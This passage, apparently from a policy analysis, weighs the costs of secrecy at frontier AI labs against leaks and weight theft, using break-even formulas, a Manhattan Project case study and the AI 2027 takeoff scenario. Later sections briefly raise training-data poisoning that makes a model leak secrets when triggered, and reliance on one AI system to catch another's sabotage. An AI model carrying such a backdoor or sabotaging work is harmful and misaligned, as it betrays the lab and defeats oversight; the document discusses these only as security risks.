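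If the rival were another American lab, more of the leakage would presumably come from staff who change jobs and talk to former colleagues, and less from spies. Compartments might then stop a larger share, but the rival would be nearly as fast as the leader, so the break-even slowdown would still be tiny.

### Several routes for the same idea

An idea has to leak only once, but the formula adds up the routes as if each leaked different ideas. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of leaking a particular idea, the chance that it leaks is 87.5%. Closing one route reduces the chance to 75%, and closing two reduces it to 50%. A lab that closes two of the three therefore prevents only 43% of such leaks, and it would have to close the last route to prevent the other 57%.

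Delaying a leak also helps. Suppose that each 50% chance is spread over a year and that the rival would rediscover the idea by the end of the year anyway. With all three routes open, the lab has the idea to itself for about five months on average. With one route open, it has nearly nine. By this measure, closing two routes saves 52% of the time the lab would have lost to leaks, which is better than 43% but still well short of two-thirds (own calculation).

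Hiring a researcher, reading internal messages and recruiting a spy can all reveal the same training recipe, so blocking one of them may prevent less leakage than its share in the table. To allow for this overlap, each route's share should include only what wouldn't have leaked some other way. Distillation overlaps less with the other routes, because a model's answers rarely reveal how its developers trained it. Spies and hackers can also respond to secrecy by switching to routes that are still open, which would make the fractions blocked in the table too high.

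Overlap between attack vectors can help the defender too. An operation often has to combine several vectors, and when it needs all of them in succession, blocking any one stops it. Three independent steps that each have a 50% chance of success would all succeed only 12.5% of the time. This should make complicated intrusions easier to prevent than leaks by employees, which may take only one conversation.

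### How many people can know a secret

Dean estimates how many employees with access to a leading lab's newest insights are leaking them to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He starts with 0.5% for the leading American company, which he says is roughly consistent with the rate among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. His estimate peaks at 1% in 2026. He expects about 2,000 people to have access through that year, until AI takes over much of the research and the company can cut the number to 200 and then around 100.

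The table shows the chance that at least one person with access is compromised, assuming that each has the same independent chance (own calculations).

| People with access | 0.5% compromised | 1% compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 40 | 18% | 33% |

At the 0.5% rate, cutting access from 2,000 people to 200 reduces the expected number of spies from ten to one. But if a single spy is enough to reveal everything, the chance of a leak falls only from near certainty to 63%.

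In Dean's scenario, the last spy loses access when the company cuts the number of people with access from 200 to 100. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 is, so the scenario is plausible. At 1%, that chance is only 37%. Stricter vetting should lower the rate, but a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the few people who still had access. Dean assumes that these two effects roughly cancel.

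### Why compartments might work better than this

The calculation so far has assumed that a single spy exposes every secret, which compartments are designed to prevent. Suppose a lab divides the 200 people into five compartments of 40, each with a fifth of the valuable secrets. At the 0.5% rate, the chance of a spy somewhere in the lab is still 63%. But each compartment has only an 18% chance of containing one, so on average 18% of the secrets are exposed, compared with 63% without compartments. This prevents 71% of the expected loss without removing anyone from the project (own calculation). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect level 4 barriers to confine even a planted employee to one area of research.

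Real compartments would do somewhat worse. Secrets aren't equally valuable, and a spy would try to join the team with the best ones. Some managers need to see several compartments. A single compact insight, such as the attention mechanism, may also be enough to give a rival most of the benefit.

A lab may also not need to give 200 people access to the details of a breakthrough, if Aschenbrenner is right that only dozens need them. At the 0.5% rate, a group of 40 would have an 18% chance of including a spy, even without further compartments. The basic idea might still leak because more people need to know it, but a rival that knew only the idea would have to work out the details itself.

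Aschenbrenner's best evidence that private companies can keep such secrets is still the trading firms, whose employees could reveal a strategy in an hour and earn a fortune by doing so. If those firms can keep their strategies secret, perhaps AI labs can do the same with training recipes.

The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms have advantages that AI labs lack. They don't sell the public a product that answers millions of questions and so exposes what their methods can do. Two firms that use the same strategy tend to reduce each other's profits, so a stolen strategy is worth less to the buyer than a training method that still works when everyone uses it. Trading firms are also less likely to be a state's top intelligence target. The comparison may also be skewed because people more readily remember the firms that kept their edge than the ones that lost it.

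Aschenbrenner claims that better private security could stop ordinary economic espionage, but he thinks a company would need government help to withstand a state's full effort. He also claims that China wasn't yet making its most extreme efforts in 2024. If he's right, a lab could prevent a good deal of leakage for now with measures that wouldn't be enough later.

If he is right, strict secrecy might block 80% of all leakage except distillation. If distillation accounts for 30% of leakage, p would be 56%. The lab with level 5 rules for everyone would still benefit only against rivals slower than about 55% of the leader's speed. But the lab that applied those rules to only a fifth of its research labor, and slowed down by about 8%, would benefit against rivals up to about 86% as fast, provided the most valuable secrets stayed within that fifth (own calculations).

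## The Manhattan Project as a test case

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War under strict compartmentalization. It is a useful test of the break-even rule because one of its scientists listed the delays he blamed on secrecy, and historians have estimated how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb program. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years.

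### Groves's rules and the exception at Los Alamos

American officials began separating groups of uranium researchers in 1940, two years before General Leslie Groves took charge of the project. Under Groves, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors.

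Groves believed the rules also kept people working on their own tasks, an attitude the museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!" If he was right, the rules didn't slow the project and may even have sped it up, so secrecy was worthwhile however little it protected. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, reports that the historian Stanley Goldberg credited Groves's division of tasks with finishing the bomb in under three years. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. Much of the rest was construction and manufacturing, where someone who knows only one step can still do it well. But the project might have finished even sooner without compartmentalization.

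The main exception was Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought the scientists needed to exchange ideas to solve the hardest problems. This openness applied only to senior staff inside the laboratory.

The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, found the secrecy policy too restrictive and resigned on April 26, 1943. He told Oppenheimer that it meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back", according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's history. Condon was worried about losing contact with the project's other sites, which the colloquia didn't address.

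### Szilard's list of delays

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had wanted since 1939 to keep uranium research secret from Germany, but he opposed keeping it secret from the people doing it. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), he prepared his case for Vannevar Bush, who oversaw America's wartime research. He listed five cases in which he thought compartmentalization had caused considerable delay, but he quantified only one of the delays and gave no total.

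Szilard blamed restrictions on his discussions with the physicist Edward Teller for a six-month delay in recognizing how pure plutonium had to be. In January 1942, officials had told Szilard to stop talking to Teller, who hadn't been cleared.

Another delay may have mattered more. Szilard wanted to make uranium metal by treating uranium tetrafluoride with magnesium, but nobody told him that another team in the project already had the tetrafluoride. He therefore started in mid-1942 instead of 1941. The Chicago scientists achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942, within two days of getting pure enough materials, so they might well have achieved it sooner if they had got the metal earlier.

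Compartmentalization also kept scientists at Columbia University from realizing the most important fact about the bomb, that a small one was possible. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split, while Harold Urey's group was working out how to separate the rare type of uranium that splits most easily. From the fall of 1940 the two groups couldn't talk freely. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, realized that the separated uranium would make a small bomb possible and told the Americans in mid-1941. If the Columbia groups would otherwise have realized this immediately, they lost about nine months (own estimate).

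The last two cases were a late start on the theory of how to set off a bomb and slow progress on centrifuges for separating uranium.

Szilard also complained about what the Chicago scientists called the "question-answer game". When someone asked them only what distance between reactors would be safe, they made the most pessimistic assumptions and answered ten miles. The first three production reactors were ten miles apart, on a site that needed 180 miles of roads. Szilard thought the scientists would have given a very different answer if they could have weighed safety against time and materials. RAND's Dr. Chen could have the same problem, because a colleague who doesn't know why she is asking may give her a correct but useless answer.

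Vetting people by origin also deprived the project of skilled work. In June 1940, officials dissolved an advisory committee after one meeting because it included recent immigrants. One of them, Eugene Wigner, who later designed the cooling system of the production reactors, stopped working on uranium for about six months.

Szilard blamed two other delays, of four and five months, on officials who made decisions without listening to scientists. Compartmentalization contributed by making it hard for the scientists to form a common view, but secrecy probably doesn't account for all nine months.

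He was hardly a neutral witness, and he misjudged several things. He gave the water-cooled reactors little better than even odds of working, but they produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. He was also sure that no key scientist was leaking technical information, and claimed that no scientist in history had betrayed his own government in wartime. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was working at Los Alamos before the end of that year.

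The delays on Szilard's list can't be added up either. Recognizing a problem six months late doesn't delay a bomb by six months if the factories aren't ready anyway. Szilard thought the largest loss was that nobody invented better methods of separating uranium, because too few people knew the basic facts. Such methods could have sped up the factories themselves, but he admitted nobody could measure this loss.

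### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security staff listened to phone calls and read mail but didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, told the Soviet Union how to detonate a bomb by implosion, that is, by compressing the nuclear material with ordinary explosives. He also gave it a sketch showing the bomb's components and main dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project.

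In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway adds that Fuchs revealed plutonium's tendency to split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium, so they couldn't have measured this themselves. Their first bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, also passed on the implosion design, according to *Atomic spies*. Catching only one of the two men might therefore have done little to protect the design.

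Both worked in the part of the project where discussion was freest. Soviet intelligence learned less about how to produce plutonium and enriched uranium, so Soviet scientists had to work out most of that themselves, as Wellerstein notes. Compartments may have protected the factories, but the difference isn't strong evidence that they did, because industrial know-how is harder to steal than a bomb design anyway.

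The Soviet Union wasted some of the intelligence it stole. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the early reports were disinformation, and a British report that a bomb was feasible sat unused in Moscow from October 1941. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, couldn't tell most of his colleagues about the intelligence, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and they repeated research the intelligence already covered.

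### How much time the spies saved

In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, as *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that all the spies together sped up the bomb by about two years.

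Holloway thinks espionage saved the Soviet Union "months or even years". Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have built a bomb without espionage, which would mean a saving of roughly 16 to 40 months. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets repeated all the work.

American forecasts from before the first Soviet test seem to support the view that espionage saved the Soviets a few years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a forecast of a Soviet bomb in about 1951, and in 1946 the CIA expected one between 1950 and 1953. The forecasters didn't know about the spies at Los Alamos. But they may have underestimated Soviet scientists and industry, so we can't attribute the whole error to espionage.

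The strongest reason to doubt the larger estimates is that the Soviet project was short of uranium. In August 1945 its leaders didn't know where their supply would come from. Soviet scientists had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov believed saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That is as much time as Dean's lower estimate for Fuchs. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Problems producing plutonium also shut down the first production reactor for a year.

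A stolen design is of little use to a project still waiting for plutonium. The spies could have brought the Soviet test forward only if Soviet scientists would otherwise have finished the design after the plutonium was ready, or if the intelligence also sped up plutonium production. Holloway thinks the project would have been slower without the intelligence, but he gives no figure in the interview.

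The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison. The United States tested a large two-stage device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955. Holloway believes the Soviets came up with the principle themselves, partly because their scientists told the leadership that they didn't know whether the Americans had it. The Soviet Union was three years behind with this design, which it probably hadn't stolen, compared with four years for its first atomic bomb, which used a stolen design. This suggests that Soviet scientists could advance quickly without espionage, though it doesn't mean that espionage was useless, since by 1955 the Soviet Union already had reactors and experienced staff.

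Groves also tried to keep uranium itself out of Soviet hands. American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory. Like export controls on chips, this could slow a rival without slowing American research.

### Which estimates favor secrecy

The simple formula compares the months by which secrecy delays a project with the months of lead it preserves. The estimates for Fuchs and Hall cover only what leaked despite secrecy, so they don't directly give the lead it preserved. If their leaks sped up the Soviet bomb by G months and secrecy stopped a fraction p of all potential leakage, secrecy preserved Gp/(1 − p) months of lead. If it also delayed the American bomb by D months, it was worthwhile when p was greater than D/(D + G).

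To break even, secrecy had to stop the share of leakage shown in the table. The six-month delay is Szilard's figure for plutonium purity, assuming that it delayed the bomb itself. The longer delays are illustrative. The slowdowns are for the 57 months from the fall of 1940 to the first test (own calculations).

| Delay caused by secrecy | Spies saved 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
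|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (11% slowdown) | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 12 months (21% slowdown) | 67% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 18 months (32% slowdown) | 75% | 60% | 43% | 33% |

Nobody knows how much leakage secrecy prevented. If it stopped half of what would otherwise have leaked, it was worthwhile whenever it delayed the bomb by less time than the spies saved the Soviet program. The spies would have to have saved more than six months to justify a six-month delay, and more than 18 months to justify an 18-month delay.

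If industry set the pace, the spies gained less, and the leaks that secrecy prevented would also have been less useful to rivals. But secrecy would also have slowed the project less, because many of Szilard's delays would have passed while the American factories were still being built.

The table may still overstate how much lead secrecy lost, because it assumes that every month of American delay shortened the lead by a month. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. If the United States had finished six months earlier, he would probably have started his crash program earlier as well, and the lead might have been about as long. In that case, the delays lost the United States time in the war against Germany and Japan but hardly any of its lead over the Soviet Union.

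Whether Groves should have ended the exception for Los Alamos depends on how much internal compartments would have slowed the laboratory and how much they would have reduced the Soviet gain. The laboratory worked for about 27 months before the first test. If compartments had prevented half of a 12-month Soviet gain, they would have been justified even if they slowed the work by up to 22%. With a six-month gain, the limit would have been 11% (own calculations). The bomb's designers depended so much on each other's ideas that compartments could easily have slowed them more than that.

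### Differences from an AI lab

An 11% slowdown could let a domestic rival overtake a frontier lab, but the Manhattan Project had no American competitor.

The Manhattan Project's scientists also had nowhere comparable to go. When Condon resigned and Wigner withdrew, the project lost their work but no rival gained it. An AI researcher frustrated by compartmentalization can join a competitor, so the same rules would probably stop a smaller share of leakage at an AI lab and drive away more of its staff.

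Outsiders could learn little by studying the product. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked, which was valuable information, but not how to build one. According to Holloway, Soviet scientists who analyzed debris from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 could tell that the bomb was thermonuclear but didn't work out its design. By contrast, outsiders can distill a public AI model by training their own model on its outputs.

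The bomb project also had a clear finish. Groves needed to keep the design secret until the project reached a fixed goal, and a six-month delay from secrecy would have set it back only once. An AI lab that has trained one model starts on the next, so secrecy keeps slowing it down. The fixed-period formula suits the bomb, but it can underestimate the effect of a permanent slowdown.

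## How the speed of takeoff changes the answer

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems that do AI research speed up progress until AI is far beyond human ability. The break-even rule for a continuing race doesn't fit takeoff well, because takeoff ends, perhaps within months, and the main danger is a single theft rather than a steady leak.

A lead in calendar months also becomes a poor measure of how much two labs' systems differ. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the scenario behind Dean's security estimates, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and that year AI systems make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it would be with people alone. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but AI now makes OpenBrain's progress 25 times as fast, up from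 10 times in June.

A six-month lead at the earlier pace is worth 9 to 12 months of normal algorithmic progress. A two-month lead at the later pace is worth 20 to 50 months (own calculation). So the gap in algorithms has probably more than doubled, even though the lead is two-thirds shorter in calendar time.

The gap wouldn't grow forever, because very fast research uses up the available discoveries quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if human researchers would reach diminishing returns after five to ten years, AI systems working 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival one month behind would then be badly outclassed for a few weeks and nearly level afterwards, unless the leader had used those weeks to gain a lasting advantage.

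### Theft of an automated researcher

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal the weights of a model able to do AI research just before takeoff. Stolen weights normally go out of date, but China could use this model to do the research needed to improve it. China could then start its own takeoff at once, even if it had been far behind, and in his view any American lead would vanish.

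IFP, a think tank that reviewed the evidence on automated AI research in August 2026, also expects foreign governments to make such a model a priority target. It thinks AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to steal a model while only the lab is using it, because months may pass before its public release. A rival that stole a model three months after the lab finished it would still be about three months behind.

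It is very uncertain how much secrecy could reduce the chance of this theft. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private security effort. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. This is one person's judgment, reported secondhand in 2024, but it suggests that compartments and company-run vetting wouldn't be enough.

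Clearances matter more than compartments here, because the thief wants a file rather than a technique, and an administrator with the right passwords may be the easiest way to get it.

### Break-even for a single takeoff

Suppose takeoff would last T months at full speed. Secrecy that slows the leader by c stretches it to T/(1 − c) months, which is a delay of cT/(1 − c). Suppose also that a theft would erase a lead of g calendar months, and that secrecy reduces the chance of a theft from q₀ to q₁. Secrecy then preserves (q₀ − q₁)g months of lead on average, and it breaks even when

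cT/(1 − c) = (q₀ − q₁)g

If S stands for the months preserved, the right-hand side, the break-even slowdown is S/(T + S). (The formula is an own derivation, and the inputs are illustrative unless a source is named.)

For example, a lab might be six months ahead and think that secrecy would reduce the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, which would preserve 2.4 months of its lead on average. The table shows the break-even slowdown for takeoffs of different lengths, and how it falls if installing the secrecy measures delays the lab by a month or if the lead is only two months.

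| Length of takeoff at full speed | Six-month lead | Six-month lead, one month lost to installation | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44% | 32% | 21% |
| 6 months | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| 12 months | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| 24 months | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 36 months | 6% | 4% | 2% |

A faster takeoff justifies a much larger slowdown because the theft erases the same six months of lead however long takeoff lasts, while the delay from the slowdown grows with the length of takeoff. The illustrative lab with level 5 rules works about 25% more slowly, so it would lose one month in a three-month takeoff and four months in a 12-month one. It would break even in a takeoff of about seven months.

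Level 3 rules would slow work by about 5%, delaying a 12-month takeoff by only 0.6 months. But RAND didn't design level 3 to stop states. If the rules reduced the chance of theft only from 60% to 50%, they would preserve 0.6 months of lead, equal to the delay, and the lab would have no net gain.

In a three-month takeoff, level 5 rules give the lab a longer lead on average than no secrecy (3.8 months instead of 2.4), but they also create a risk of finishing behind. With the rules, the lab has an 80% chance of finishing five months ahead and a 20% chance of finishing a month behind. It would fall behind if the model were stolen, because the thief would have the same model and no such rules. Without secrecy, the lab has a 40% chance of finishing six months ahead and a 60% chance of finishing tied.

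The formula assumes that the theft happens at the start of takeoff. If it happened at the end, the leader's earlier delays would no longer matter once the rival had caught up, and the break-even slowdown for a 12-month takeoff would be 20% instead of 17%. But a slower takeoff gives thieves more time. A 25% slowdown would turn 12 months into 16, and if the monthly risk stayed the same, a 20% chance of theft would rise to about 26%.

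It also assumes that the rival is as fast as the leader once it has the model, which is doubtful if the rival has fewer chips. A rival that ran the stolen model at half the leader's speed would need 24 months for a takeoff that takes the leader 12, so the leader would still finish a year ahead. But the theft would save the rival the time needed to build such a model itself. Secrecy can therefore preserve as many months of lead as before without changing who finishes first.

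The formula leaves out ordinary leaks of insights. If secrecy also prevented some of those during takeoff, it would justify a somewhat larger slowdown.

### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system monitoring network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, but China still gets the model.

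Even after the theft, DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has about half as much computing power. IFP estimates that the real American advantage over China in computing power is about tenfold in 2026. If most of that advantage lasted, a real thief would probably gain less from a stolen model than DeepCent does.

After the theft, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, so OpenBrain seems to lose about four months of lead. The true loss is probably larger. DeepCent's weaker models helped less with research, so it was already falling further behind in algorithms and would presumably have continued to without the theft.

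The US government then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. OpenBrain also cuts access, as Dean forecasts, from about 2,000 people to 200 and then around 100, partly by firing employees and partly by separating them from each other's work. In May it gets two months to obtain security clearances for everyone working on its models. Most employees get clearance quickly, but OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, whom it fears might become whistleblowers.

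One spy still gets through and sends algorithmic secrets to Beijing until wiretaps expose the spy in August. Such a breach is likely at the rates Dean assumes.

Critics of the scenario find it harder to believe that China steals the weights only once, since it already has insiders at OpenBrain and knows the company's systems. It could also train its own models on the outputs of OpenBrain's newer ones. The case for a single theft is that OpenBrain can quickly close most of the fast connections out of its data centers, so copying a later model would take months. China is also only two or three months behind by then, so it would gain less from a second theft.

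Slow connections protect large files much better than small ones, though. If a speed limit meant that copying a full model took three months, a thief who could compress the model to a tenth of its size would need only nine days. Labs have also come to rely more on reinforcement learning after the main training run, and a thief may be able to copy much of what this adds from the model's answers. A second theft therefore seems more likely than the scenario allows.

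Repeated theft could make secrecy more or less worthwhile. It puts more lead at risk, because a leader that pulls ahead again can lose its new lead too. But if a determined state will probably succeed eventually, secrecy may not reduce the risk much. Measures that cut the chance of theft from 90% to 70% would preserve only 1.2 months of a six-month lead, and the break-even slowdown for a 12-month takeoff would be 9%.

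A very fast takeoff also gives a thief fewer chances. An operation that takes months to prepare might fit into a three-month takeoff once, if at all. If this lowered the chance of theft to 30% without secrecy and 10% with it, the break-even slowdown for that takeoff would be 29% instead of the 44% in the table.

### Security takes longer to build than a takeoff may last

The high break-even slowdown for a fast takeoff is of little use to a lab whose security isn't ready. Aschenbrenner thinks the infrastructure to protect weights from states probably takes many years to develop, because it requires new hardware, very different data centers and several rounds of trial and error. Thiergart and colleagues agree that labs can't add it at short notice. For instance, a lab that wants better security features in its chips has to approach the chipmaker before the chip's basic design is settled.

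Protections for insights also take a long time to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that expect to need level 4 to start early on shielded buildings, travel policies and programs for detecting insider threats.

Dean is more optimistic, but even he expects a top-priority government effort to need about 12 months to raise a lab's weight security from level 3 to level 5, assuming help from AI systems with superhuman hacking skills. He expects level 5 protection for insights in 2028, after another three to six months of moving researchers and disconnecting networks. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the current path, labs probably won't reach level 5 before AI systems can automate AI research.

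According to Aschenbrenner, a lab that reaches takeoff unprepared would have to choose between pressing ahead and waiting for its security program to finish. If it presses ahead, China may end up with the model, but if it waits, it may lose its lead anyway. With the earlier inputs, secrecy preserves 2.4 months of lead, so a longer wait would lose more lead than it saved, even if the finished measures caused no further slowdown. A twelve-month wait would be twice as long as the lab's entire six-month lead.

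Preparing in advance, as the SL5 Task Force recommends, solves only part of this problem. The Task Force allows six months for activation, and a three-month takeoff would be over before then. The lab would have to activate the rules before takeoff, so it would work more slowly for longer.

Suppose the lab with level 5 rules activates them when six months of normal work remain before a three-month takeoff. It loses three months, two before takeoff and one during it, and preserves only 2.4. The break-even slowdown falls from 44% to 21%. The rules would also protect insights during the extra months, offsetting some of the loss. But nobody will know exactly when six months remain, and a lab that activated the rules a year of normal work earlier would lose another four months.

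A government facility could shorten the wait for at least some uses. IFP wants officials to build a prototype of a highly secure data center where a lab could move its most sensitive weights if necessary. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. Either would cost much less than training runs that, according to AI Frontiers, cost nearly $1 billion. But the facility would be for running finished models, and a lab would also need to train new ones and run huge numbers of experiments during takeoff.

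Aschenbrenner's warning about the damage a late crackdown would do doesn't quite fit *AI 2027*, in which the rushed clearances are "only somewhat costly" because AI systems already do most of the work. Both may be right about different security measures. Losing staff matters less once AI systems do the research, but a shielded building takes just as long to construct.

A lab could therefore start on buildings and chips early and delay the harshest personnel rules until people matter less, but its insights would stay exposed in the meantime. Aschenbrenner thinks insights need protection against state actors years before weights do, because researchers are inventing the techniques for automated AI research now.

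### Secrecy when AI systems do the research

As AI automates more of a lab's research, restricting who can work on it should slow the lab down much less. Under the labor conversion used earlier, a lab that lost 90% of its research staff today would slow down by about two-thirds (own calculation). In *AI 2027*, removing every human from OpenBrain in June 2027 would slow its research by 50%, and presumably by less if the best hundred stayed. By September its people can barely follow what the AI systems are doing, so excluding them would slow research very little.

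When fewer people are involved, less can leak through gossip and departures. A lab may also keep its best model to itself, which prevents rivals from distilling it. Holding back a product is expensive today, but Thiergart and colleagues expect that labs close to full automation will get more of a model's economic value from internal research than from selling access. In the illustrative breakdown, strict secrecy stopped 41% of all leakage, and distillation accounted for 30%. If the lab ended distillation by withholding the model, strict secrecy would stop about 59% of the remaining leakage (own calculation).

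AI systems could also watch for leaks. Dean's forecast relies mostly on superhuman AI surveillance for the last step to level 5 protection of insights. A trusted system with access to every compartment could also recover some of the speed lost to compartments. It could answer Dr. Chen's question about data mixtures without showing her the recipe, and warn two teams that they were running the same experiment.

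But such a system would be a very attractive target, since anyone who gained control of it would have all the lab's secrets. Firing staff also doesn't stop an attacker from poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights when triggered, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about.

Rules that restrict the models themselves could slow progress far more if AI speeds up experiments. In the earlier example of a project with week-long experiments, a one-day approval for each slowed progress by 17%. If AI systems cut each experiment to half a day, the same approval would slow it by 67%. To keep the slowdown at 17%, the lab would have to approve each experiment in about 50 minutes, assuming an eight-hour working day (own calculations).

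The less restricted network that Thiergart and colleagues put around the Weight Enclaves would avoid some of this delay, because AI systems could run their experiments there. But training, fine-tuning and running a protected model would still have to wait for the enclaves' code checks. A lab could have AI systems do most of the checking, but it would then rely on one AI system to catch another's sabotage.

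Security might also limit how many copies of its best model a lab can run, for example because only some of its data centers are secure enough. If those copies did nearly all the research and the lab could run only half as many, it would slow by about 28% under the same labor conversion. That is slightly more than the illustrative lab lost to all its level 5 rules combined. So the rules that slow a lab most during takeoff may be quite different from those that slow it most now.

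### Is automation already speeding up progress?

Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, which claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this will happen by 2028, according to IFP. A simple forecast by METR puts the automation of over 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

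AI systems are getting better at the tasks involved. IFP says the length of software tasks they can complete doubles roughly every seven months, which is close to the long-run average. *AI 2027* notes that METR has found a doubling time of about four months since 2024. Given the same amount of time, Anthropic's models also outperform people on a task that involves making AI training faster. In an open-ended safety research project lasting five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

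These results are impressive, but Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models. Research is also easier to automate when a score shows which attempt worked. Choosing which questions to study is harder to test, and IFP considers the evidence on it less clear.

The evidence is mixed on whether all this has made AI progress faster. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models began a new, steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Anthropic could have sped up without moving the frontier for the whole industry, but a few models above the old trend are weak evidence of a new one. Epoch AI's result seems the better guide for now because it covers many companies, though it might miss an acceleration limited to unreleased models.

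Full automation might not cause a fast takeoff. IFP thinks it could just keep progress on its current trend, or that a shortage of data could slow progress. AI systems may also improve at mathematics and programming, where they can check their answers, without getting much better at messier work. The race would then continue much as before, and the ordinary rule, p(1 − r), would be a better guide than the takeoff formula.

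Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that takeoff could be up to five times faster or slower than in their scenario. The AI systems in that scenario go from roughly matching research engineers to surpassing people at everything over the course of 2027, so the same progress could take anywhere from 2.4 months to five years. With a six-month lead and the same chances of theft as before, the break-even slowdown would be 50% if it took 2.4 months and 4% if it took five years.

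A lab that has to choose its rules in advance should base them on the average length of takeoff, because the delay they cause is proportional to how long takeoff lasts. If takeoffs of 3, 12 and 36 months were equally likely, the average would be 17 months and the break-even slowdown about 12%. The lab with level 5 rules would lose 5.7 months on average to preserve 2.4 months of lead. It could reduce the average loss to 1.7 months by dropping the rules once it had done the work that would take six months without them, but a thief might wait until then.

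## Whose lead is counted and what the saved months are worth

A lab and its government can disagree about whether secrecy is worthwhile even when they agree on every number. The lab cares about its lead over all its competitors, including American ones. The government may care only about the best American lab's lead over the best Chinese one, whichever American company holds it.

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of a domestic competitor that works just as fast, and nothing leaks between them. If the leader alone accepts a 10% slowdown, it loses a tenth of a month of lead every month, so the competitor catches up after 20 months. If both labs accept the slowdown, the leader stays two months ahead. (Inputs here and below are illustrative unless they come from a named source, and the calculations are own.)

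Secrecy would also reduce leaks to the competitor, but not by enough to keep the leader ahead. If 5% of the lead leaked each month and secrecy halved that, the competitor would catch up after about 16 months. Without secrecy, the leader would still be almost a month ahead at that point.

### Why a lab won't act alone

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He concedes that a 10% slowdown might damage one lab's business, but thinks the country would clearly be better off if every lab accepted it. The commons argument is better than his comparison of 90% with 0%, because it doesn't depend on China stealing everything.

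The country also gains little when only one lab is careful, because the leading labs know many of the same things. A spy who can't get a training recipe from the most secure lab can try the least secure one. The table assumes that the two labs in the example both know the same insight, and that each has a 50% chance of leaking it to China within a year. It also assumes that secrecy cuts a lab's chance of leaking the insight to 20% and slows that lab by 10%.

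| Who adopts secrecy | Leader's lead over the competitor after a year | Chance that the insight reaches China |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 2.0 months | 75% |
| Only the leader | 0.8 months | 60% |
| Only the competitor | 3.2 months | 60% |
| Both labs | 2.0 months | 36% |

Each lab is 1.2 months better off against the other without secrecy, whatever the other does. But if both forgo secrecy, China is about twice as likely to get the insight as it would be if both adopted it. With five labs, secrecy at one would reduce the chance of a leak only from 97% to 95%. Secrecy at all five would reduce it to 67%.

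This applies only to insights that several labs share. A lab that makes a discovery nobody else knows about can protect it without other labs' help and keep the benefit, which may be why labs guard their model architectures so closely.

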